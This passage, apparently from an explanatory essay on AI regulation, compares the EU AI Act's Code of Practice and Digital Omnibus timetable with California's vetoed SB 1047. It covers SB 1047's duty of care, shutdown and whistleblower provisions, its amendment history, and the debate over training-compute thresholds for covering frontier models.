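4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards, or holds back or withdraws the model.
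5. It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

This is roughly what the senators' four programs lacked. A developer that found its model giving good instructions for making nerve gas could not just file the result and release the model. But the developer still sets the limit in step 3, at least at first, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to make it lenient.

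Signing the Code is voluntary, but everyone covered by Articles 53 and 55 must meet the duties in them. Developers that sign can point to the Code to show that they comply, while others must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the Code as an "adequate voluntary tool", and the member states agreed.

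By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and some smaller companies had signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act.

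Following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies. Following an official EU standard would, for the duties the standard covers, but the Code was meant to fill the gap until such a standard exists. The Commission had the power to give the Code general validity across the EU through a formal act. The Digital Omnibus removed that power on the grounds that a code with such limited legal effect didn't need it.

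### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus grew out of a wider campaign to cut red tape. In the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, the stated aims include strengthening European competitiveness and lightening burdens on businesses. The most important change was to the dates. These are the main ones as they stand in December 2026:

| Date | What starts to apply |
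|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes; enforcement of the model duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on sale before August 2025 |
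| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for sensitive uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The final law delays the hiring tool's deadline by 16 months and the medical device's by 12. The Commission had first proposed start dates that depended on when standards and other help for companies were ready, with these dates as the latest possible. The final law has only the fixed dates, which rules out an earlier start and lets companies plan for a known deadline.

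The Omnibus removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. The Commission can also lift particular AI duties for other products if their own product law already protects people equally well.

Other duties became lighter. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must "take measures to support" that knowledge. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system that only makes an elevator more convenient, for instance by predicting which floor to wait on, shouldn't count as one unless its failure would endanger someone.

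The amendment barely changed the duties on models. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause in European AI regulation, and the table supports this. But it is a long pause for the rules on high-risk systems, which make up most of the Act.

### Burden, delay and vague duties

In the summer of 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. Companies complained that the Act was expensive to follow and hard to understand. The EU has largely conceded this about the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the Omnibus that the burden was "heavier than expected", and blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

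Late standards are a serious problem for a law of this kind. A toy maker can follow a general requirement that toys be safe because a standard gives it the details. The company in Milan has a general requirement but, so far, few details. It can hire lawyers to predict them, but a large competitor can afford better legal advice.

The EU's main reply has been to help smaller companies. It has extended simplified duties to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized business. The European Commission estimated that this would help another 8,250 companies, but that figure doesn't measure how much any of them will save. Defenders of the Act can also point to a forecast, made before the law existed, that 85% of systems would have no duties.

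Because of the postponement, the high-risk rules will not help a job applicant whom a biased tool rejects in early 2027. She can still rely on anti-discrimination and data protection law, which the Act leaves in place, but she may find it hard to prove her case without the logs and documentation that the Act would have required.

A company that lawfully puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 can also keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible. This may not matter much for software, which companies tend to update constantly, but somebody will have to decide which updates are significant.

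The complaint about the rules for models is that developers' duties are too vague. Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The Commission has responded with guidelines and the Code. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines also clarify that a company that modifies someone else's model doesn't automatically take on all of a model developer's duties.

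These answers help more with who has duties than with how much safety is enough. For the second question, developers have the Code, and Kaplan's objection shows the difficulty with it. If the Commission leaves the duties broad, companies complain that they don't know what to do, and if it backs a detailed code, some complain that the details were never in the law. Both complaints have some merit, but negotiators would have struggled to put the details in the law itself. When they settled the text in December 2023, nobody knew how to test a model for most of these risks with much confidence, and any test they had written into it would probably be obsolete by now.

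## The case for a duty of care in SB 1047

Californians already owe one another a duty of care. The state's civil code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A homeowner who ignores a rotten porch step may have to pay when a mail carrier falls through it, even though no statute specifies how often he must inspect the porch.

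State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 ended up relying on a duty of care, as the civil code does. This approach avoids some of the difficulty the EU's negotiators had in writing detailed safety duties for models, because lawmakers can require a company to be as careful as a sensible company would be and let it choose its own tests. But SB 1047 went further than the civil code. The developer's duties would have begun before anyone was harmed, and they would have included writing down in advance how it planned to be careful.

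The bill dealt only with "critical harm". In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), this means one of four things:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
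- other harms to public safety and security that are about as grave

Harm from a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly would therefore not count, nor would harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This last exception covers a model that repeats a chemistry textbook, but not one that pieces together a bioweapon from obscure virology papers. The virology example comes from *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, who was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

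### From the training run to the release

SB 1047 would require a company to protect a covered model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification before it starts training the model. A covered model is one that exceeds the bill's thresholds for training compute and cost. The protections would have to suit the risks, including those from attackers with great expertise and resources (presumably foreign intelligence services, for example).

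The developer must also be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which means stopping the training, the model itself, and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. If a power company relies on the model, the developer must take into account the disruption that shutting it down could cause. The duty does not cover copies that other people have downloaded to their own machines, because the developer does not control them.

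The bill also requires a safety and security protocol, its name for a safety framework. It is fairly specific about the protocol's form but leaves most of the substance to the company. The protocol must state the company's rules clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether the company has followed them. It must include a testing procedure and explain how the tests account for changes people make after training, such as removing the model's safeguards or giving it new tools. The company must also consider whether someone could use its model to create another dangerous model. It must describe when it would shut its model down and how it can amend the protocol, and put senior staff in charge of making sure everybody follows the protocol.

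Once the company has trained the model, it must assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for somebody else to repeat them. It must also take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people can trace the model's actions back to the model. Investigators of a cyberattack could then work out which model was responsible.

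The company may not release the model if there is an unreasonable risk that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also may not use such a model internally, for example to write software, except for training, evaluation and complying with the law.

If a model gave good instructions for making nerve gas, SB 1047 would require its developer to ask whether the instructions go beyond what an ordinary person can find, whether its safeguards stop people from getting them, and whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. The legislators did not define "unreasonable", so the developer would have to decide for itself what the word means and perhaps defend that decision in court.

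After release, the company must re-evaluate its procedures and safeguards every year, pay for an outside audit, and send the state attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The signer must describe the critical harms the model might cause, assess the risk that the protocol won't be enough to prevent them, and explain how they checked that the company had complied. The company must also report safety incidents to the attorney general.

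The first of these statements would have been due within 30 days after release, and by then customers might have been using the model for a month. This timing is the clearest sign that SB 1047 was not a licensing law. The attorney general would have received a redacted copy of the protocol before training, but the company would not have had to wait for an answer. No official would have had to approve the protocol, the test results or the release.

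The attorney general could still have asked a judge for an injunction, an order that might stop a release. Calvin describes the bar for this as high but reachable, because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. SB 1047 would therefore have required the attorney general to convince a judge to stop a release, whereas a licensing system requires the company to satisfy a regulator before it can release a model.

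### How a court would judge reasonable care

The legislators gave courts four things to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol
- how faithfully it put the protocol into practice
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated, documented and managed the risks

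All four factors are "relevant but not conclusive". Suppose hackers use a model to shut down a port and cause $700 million in damage. If the developer's protocol called for three weeks of testing by cybersecurity experts, but the developer stopped after four days because a competitor was about to launch, that would count heavily against it. If the experts had worked for the full three weeks and missed a technique that nobody in the industry knew about, the developer would probably have taken reasonable care, even though the damage would be the same.

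Comparing a developer with its competitors lets the standard of care change without a new law. If one company finds a better test and others adopt it, a company that keeps using the old one starts to look careless. Unfortunately, the standard can also fall. If every developer cuts its testing to a week, each can cite the others in its defense. A court could still find all of them careless, since no single factor is decisive, but it would need experts to explain what a better test looks like.

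In a July letter to the legislature, the AI company Anthropic (2024) gave probably the best explanation of why a developer should owe this duty. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic argued that AI models are different because developers can train them to refuse to help. A developer that can prevent a disaster should therefore have to look for possible misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

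This flexibility would have left developers uncertain about whether they were complying. SB 1047 had no equivalent of the EU's official standards, which give companies that follow them a presumption of compliance. A Californian developer would have had to consider industry practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but following that guidance would not have guaranteed compliance. The developer might not have known whether its care was reasonable until a court ruled.

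### Cloud customers, whistleblowers and CalCompute

SB 1047 would have required operators of very large computing clusters to find out who their customers were, much as banks must before opening accounts. When a customer wanted enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it was paying and what the computing was for, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to repeat the check each time the customer returned and keep the records for seven years. It would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's training runs and models promptly.

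This duty was milder than the proposal from Microsoft's Brad Smith to license the data centers themselves. It addressed one of Blumenthal's worries, that a foreign customer could rent the computing power that export controls stopped it from buying. Anthropic thought the duty duplicated federal requirements and had little to do with how safely developers behave, so it wanted legislators to delete it.

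The whistleblower rules came as employees were complaining in public. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in which they wrote that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with three paragraphs from the letter.

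Under the bill, a developer could not stop employees from reporting to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules. The same protection applied if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be a covered model and the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks counted as employees. Developers also had to provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints and give the person who complained monthly updates.

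Anthropic thought an earlier version of the bill's whistleblower protections was too broad, and said its provisions on contractors seemed to cover everyone from data labelers to food vendors. But some opponents of the bill liked the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

### From a safety certificate to reasonable care

Wiener's original bill used a standard other than reasonable care. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between the bill's introduction in February 2024 and its final version.

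At first, SB 1047 required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, even after other people had modified it. A hazardous capability was one that would make a catastrophe significantly easier to cause. Under the 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), if the new model would be no more capable than another that already had a positive determination, the developer could certify it as safe, under penalty of perjury, and avoid most of the duties. Otherwise, the developer had to take precautions much like those in the final bill, and its protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not lead to a critical harm. It also could not train the model if an unreasonable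 risk remained, whereas the final text bans only use and release in that case.

Legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" later that month, according to the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption and listed this among the changes that would "clarify and strengthen" the bill. Developers could then no longer avoid the duties by certifying that a model was safe, so every covered model needed a protocol that gave reasonable assurance.

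By this time the certificates were also controversial. Y Combinator, which funds startups, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail under the bill, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*. This was an exaggeration, because perjury means knowingly swearing to something false. The April text also protected a developer that made a "good faith error" about its model's safety, if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied with the other rules.

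The largest changes to the bill came in August, and many of them began with Anthropic. In its July letter, the company declined to support the bill as it stood and proposed what it called a deterrence model. Developers would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but the state would not decide its contents. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic cited its own safety policy, which had taken months to write and still proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product launch. It thought a state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong things.

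Wiener accepted part of this. On 15 August he announced amendments that replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", added the list of things for courts to consider, and dropped both the references to perjury and the plan for a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Calvin explains the new standard by saying that models can behave in unexpected ways and developers can't foresee every harm. "Reasonable care" was also the most common standard in existing liability law. Under another amendment, developers no longer had to name specific tests before training, because they often work out which tests they need as they go. Instead, they would record the tests they had used before release.

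Wiener said he had not adopted everything Anthropic asked for, but believed he had met its core concerns (Pluribus News). The bill kept the duties on computing clusters and most of the whistleblower rules. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version it had wanted, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. It was still uneasy about the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and about audits in which an outsider would have to measure something as loose as reasonable care.

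Kohler reports that some advocates thought Wiener had given away too much. Brookings expected the move to reasonable care to bring less rigor in safety and more legal certainty. The wording seems to support that view. A company can take reasonable care and still be unsure that its model is safe, whereas "reasonable assurance" suggests it has grounds for confidence. But since nobody could be very confident about any of these tests in 2024, the stricter standard might have forced developers to overstate their confidence or stop.

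### The supporters' case

Wiener called the resulting bill a "light touch, commonsense measure" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). His best-known supporters were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientists who had won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. On 7 August, they wrote to the state's leaders with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They stressed that the bill required no license or permission, let companies assess their own risks, and would not make a developer automatically liable if a catastrophe happened.

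Large developers had also already promised to do much of this. At a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies had committed to publish safety frameworks. But a company could drop a voluntary promise, and Anthropic pointed out that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their own protocols or test results. Bengio and colleagues noted that AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops, and thought companies had "massive incentives" to take too little care.

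When investors called the dangers science fiction, the bill's supporters replied that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. This argument is only partly convincing. A developer that never caused a catastrophe would never have to pay for one, but it would still have to write the protocol, run the tests and hire the auditor every year. The argument is stronger if those costs are small compared with the $100 million or more it takes to train a covered model. Anthropic, which would have had to pay them, considered the burden feasible.

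### Open models, startups and Congress

Much of the opposition came from people who release or use open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would "shackle open-source development", because nobody would want to build on a model its developer might have to shut down. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, made the same point in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She also expected developers to stop releasing their models if they might be liable for what strangers did with them, and cited a federal report from the previous month that had advised against restricting open models for now.

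The complaint about shutdowns was mostly mistaken. The Assembly's privacy committee had explained in June that developers needed a shutdown switch only for models they controlled, and that downloaded models would not contain one. The final text makes this clearer by including the words "controlled by a developer" in each part of the shutdown definition that covers a finished model or its copies. A startup that rents access to a model on the developer's servers could lose that access in a shutdown, but the developer can withdraw the model even without the bill.

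The objection about liability is harder to dismiss. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so it would have to judge before release what others might do after removing the safeguards. Wiener's August amendments eased this somewhat by holding the developer responsible only if its model had materially enabled the harm, and by exempting people who spent less than $10 million modifying a covered model from developers' duties. A developer might still decide that releasing a very capable open model was too risky. Lofgren saw that as a loss to science and small companies. Bengio saw it as closer to the bill's purpose, because open models can do irreversible harm and he did not think terms of service that forbid illegal use would prevent it.

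Lofgren's other main objection was that the science was too young. Nobody had standardized tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm, and the guidance that developers were supposed to follow did not exist yet. She thought legislators should deal with harms for which there was evidence, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener answered that other bills dealt with those. Developers also only had to "consider" the missing guidance. Anthropic agreed that the science was immature but concluded that a duty to manage catastrophic risks would give companies a reason to improve it. The company expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years, and by that estimate settled tests might have come too late.

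Startups worried about the bill's effect on California. Meta told Wiener that it could make the state unfavorable to AI development, according to ThePrint. Wiener replied that he was concerned with "incredibly large and powerful models" that, as far as anyone knew, did not exist yet, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Bengio and colleagues argued that moving away would not help a company, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, and they found it absurd that large companies would abandon an economy of that size. Lofgren countered that Meta had just held back some of its advanced models from the EU, a bigger market than California, because of the rules there. A company can withhold a model while staying in a market, and this would hurt small companies that build on other people's models.

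OpenAI (2024) objected mainly to California being the regulator. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, the same day as Anthropic's to the governor, it argued that weapons of mass destruction are a matter for national security agencies, which have the expertise, and that states would compete with them for the few people who understand the subject. It also warned that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Wiener responded that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly fair, because although OpenAI did mention the protocols and the state bodies that would oversee them, it objected that they were the federal government's responsibility.

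Most of the bill's supporters would have preferred a federal law too. Bengio and colleagues wrote that in a perfect world robust rules would exist at the federal level, and Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his own. But they did not expect Congress to pass one in time. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework gave them some reason for doubt, since it was nearly a year old by then and had not become a bill.

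The August amendments did not win over the bill's opponents in Congress. In a 19 August letter to the speaker of the Assembly, members acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems" with how the bill was constructed (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill.

### The votes and the veto

The state Senate passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate then approved the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 (Bustamante 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). Wiener's press releases give preliminary counts of 49–15 and 29–9. Support in the Senate fell slightly over the summer, even though the bill had become milder.

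Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, which might give the public a "false sense of security", and that it did not rest on enough evidence about where AI was heading. He sided with Wiener on some disputed points, agreeing that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and rejecting the argument that California had no business regulating risks to national security. He added that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. The same day, he announced that he had enlisted leading figures in AI to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

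## Which models and uses should be covered

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because of which models it would have covered. The bill's only criteria were the amount of computing used to build a model and the cost of that computing. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework gives no numerical thresholds and defines coverage by a model's ability ("sophisticated") or its use. The EU AI Act classifies AI systems by use and general-purpose models mainly by training compute.

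People disagree about which models and uses to cover because they disagree about where the danger comes from. If it comes from what a model can do, a regulator needs a way to find the most capable models, such as counting the operations used to train them. The size of the model hardly matters if the danger comes from the setting where it is used, such as a hospital or a police station.

### Where the lines are

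The lowest numerical threshold is 10^23 training operations, the level at which a model normally counts as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it applies to models that generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose the figure because it is typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Engineers use the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data.

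```
1 billion parameters × 17 trillion tokens × 6 ≈ 10^23 operations
```

The Commission's compute threshold is only indicative. For example, the Commission excludes a model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech, because it does too few things to be general-purpose, even though it used ten times the threshold. A chess program is excluded for the same reason, while an unusually capable model below the threshold counts as general-purpose. In these unusual cases, the Commission relies on a description of what the model can do, as the senators did in every case.

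A developer whose model is above the 10^25 line can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities pose none, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line. In doing so, it may consider test results, the number of users and the tools the model has access to, according to the Commission's answers to common questions.

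The California Legislature's enrolled text of SB 1047 would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, priced at average cloud rates when training began. A developer could not have gotten an exemption by showing that its model was harmless, and no official could have added a small model that looked dangerous. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year, but it could not have changed the cost threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. If the agency had cut the computing threshold to 10^24 operations, a model that cost $20 million to train would still have been exempt.

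The cost test would also have covered fewer models as computing became cheaper. A model exactly at both thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, gets 10^18 operations per dollar. If the price of computing halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, and a new model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 falls outside the law even though it is no less capable than one the law covered before.

SB 1047 had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. (CSIS gives 10^25, but the enrolled text has 3 × 10^25.) The Commission's guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model, which is about the same amount for a model near California's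 threshold for covered models.

SB 1047 seems to have left a gap below its fine-tuning threshold, probably through a drafting slip. The original developer also had duties for "covered model derivatives", which included copies fine-tuned with less computing than the threshold, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to strip out its safeguards as neither a covered model nor a derivative.

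### Five systems under three plans

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, has estimated the training compute of most of the large ones. Its estimates are 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3. Meta published Llama's parameter and token counts, so the Llama estimate is easy to check, since 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.8 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons step by step, a comment under the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives about 3 × 10^24 for the main stage of training. The last system in the table is a hypothetical small program that matches faces for a police force, and its figure is an assumption.

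| System | Training compute | The framework | EU Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes, the senators' own example | Yes, systemic risk presumed | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Probably | Yes, systemic risk presumed | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 3 × 10^24 | Probably | Basic model duties only, and fewer of them because it is open | No |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Probably | Yes, systemic risk presumed | Yes, if training cost over $100 million |
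| Police face matcher | assumed 10^19 | Yes, as a high-risk use | Yes, as a high-risk use | No |

(The table ignores start dates. All four real models came out before August 2025, so their EU duties begin only in August 2027.)

Epoch estimates that GPT-4, the senators' example of a model that should require a license, was trained with about a fifth of the computing needed for SB 1047 to cover it. The bill would therefore have imposed no duties for GPT-4, whatever it cost to train. The estimate is rough, but GPT-4 could have been covered only if the true figure were nearly five times as high.

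This difference was deliberate. Wiener wanted to cover models that did not exist yet, while the senators in 2023 were worried about one that people were already using. They later moved toward Wiener's position and used the same 10^26 threshold in a September 2025 bill, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

Three entries say "probably" because it is unclear what "sophisticated" means. DeepSeek-R1 can do most of what GPT-4 could and is better at mathematics, so it would be strange to license one and exempt the other. Describing ability in words has the advantage that the description doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper. But DeepSeek's lawyers would have had only a comparison with GPT-4 to judge whether their model needed a license.

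### Newsom's argument about size

In his veto message, Newsom argued that SB 1047 would miss dangerous small models, writing, "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous." He also argued that it would burden harmless uses of large models, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

The complaint about basic functions is the weaker one. The same model that summarizes a dentist's email can look for flaws in a power station's software, and its developer doesn't know in advance what each customer will ask for. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the alternative is to let developers build unsafe systems and then prohibit certain uses, with no way to enforce the prohibition. He seems to be right about general-purpose models, because a hospital can control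 how its own staff use a model but not what a stranger does with a copy.

Newsom was also concerned about AI that makes important decisions or handles sensitive data. The police face matcher is an example. At the size assumed in the table, its training compute is a millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, yet a false match could put the wrong person in jail. No compute threshold can identify that kind of risk. But Wiener did not write SB 1047 to prevent wrongful arrests. The face matcher is a reason to pass another law alongside SB 1047, and Newsom pointed out that he had just signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks.

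His complaint about small models is harder to answer, and SB 1047 could have done more to address it. Biden's executive order, the source of the 10^26 figure, also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, but California's legislators did not copy it. A company could have trained a model on virus genomes with 10^24 operations and had no obligations under SB 1047, even though biological weapons were in the first item on the bill's list of critical harms. The bill also would not have covered Brad Smith's example of an academic with a cheap model that could help create a dangerous virus.

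An extra provision for biology would have fixed that problem, so it is more a reason to amend the bill than to abandon compute as a criterion. Newsom's general claim that dangerous small models "may emerge" was a prediction, and he named no examples.

### The case for counting operations

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly concede that compute is a stand-in for what a model can do. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, but developers plan their computing months earlier. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" in its guidelines but uses it anyway, partly because it combines model size and the amount of data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

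A compute threshold also exempts most companies. Only a few can afford a frontier training run, and each does one perhaps once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The European Commission estimates in its answers to common questions that a training run of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros. A startup with two million euros can therefore tell that it is below the threshold without legal advice. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, it would have to work out whether its model was "sophisticated".

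Developers can easily know how much compute they used to train a model, but the figure is much harder for anyone else to check. When developers publish too little, Epoch estimates training compute from a model's test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose true figures are public, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

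Some companies do not track the exact amount of computing that goes into a model, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). It is also unclear what the total should include. A developer that uses a large model to write the training data for a small one could count the computing that went into the large model or leave it out, and the two totals might differ a hundredfold.

### Capable models from smaller training runs

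The best evidence for Newsom's prediction came after the veto. Developers used to use about a hundred times more computing power for pre-training, when a model first learns from huge amounts of text, than for the post-training that follows. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training far more productive by training models to reason. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that a developer could now reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

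Epoch illustrates this with round figures. A model that needed $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could perform about as well as one that would have needed $200 million and $2 million. The more expensive model exceeds SB 1047's cost threshold, while the cheaper one falls $78 million short.

Epoch thinks GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, although it was better at coding and search. If Epoch is also right that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations, OpenAI's best model that summer was below SB 1047's computing threshold.

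Developers can also use computing power after training, by letting the model work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and none attaches a duty to this inference compute. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could build a frontier model while staying under a training threshold. The developer could use extra inference, fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, or enlarge a model it already has. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* adds distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one and keeps much of the large model's ability, though the small model's own training run may be tiny.

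Epoch expected the pause in large training runs to be temporary. It thought developers had been making easy gains in post-training and would go back to scaling everything when those gains ran out, within a year or so. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives another reason for the pause, a shortage of chips. A run of 10^27 operations would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, did not expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027.

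At any one time, models trained with more compute also still tend to be more capable. But Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes how better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, and DeepSeek-R1, which came out two years after GPT-4, used about a seventh of its compute. A fixed compute threshold is therefore quite good at catching the first models that can do something, but bad at catching the smaller models that can do it later. How much this matters depends on the capability. If society has had time to prepare, for example by patching the software that the first model could break into, the later models may do little harm. It is harder to see how anyone could protect the public from a new virus in two years.

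### How many models cross the lines

Thresholds also cover more models every year. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, and 22 more that it could not rule out. CSIS, which also relied on Epoch's data, counted only about eighteen in May 2026, three of them above 10^26. The two counts are hard to reconcile, partly because the estimates are unstable. GPT-4.5 is below 10^26 on Epoch's 2025 list and above it in CSIS's count.

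Forecasters expect much larger numbers:

- Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030.
- *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research center GovAI, expects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

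The count of three models above 10^26 in May 2026 suggests that the first forecast was too high, at least for models whose size the public can estimate. The shift to post-training would explain some of the shortfall, and secrecy may explain some of the rest. In September 2026, Epoch's largest known training run was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, even though newer models had long been more capable.

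A regime that EU lawmakers designed for a handful of companies could soon apply to dozens of models. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu). Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold in July 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the presumption.

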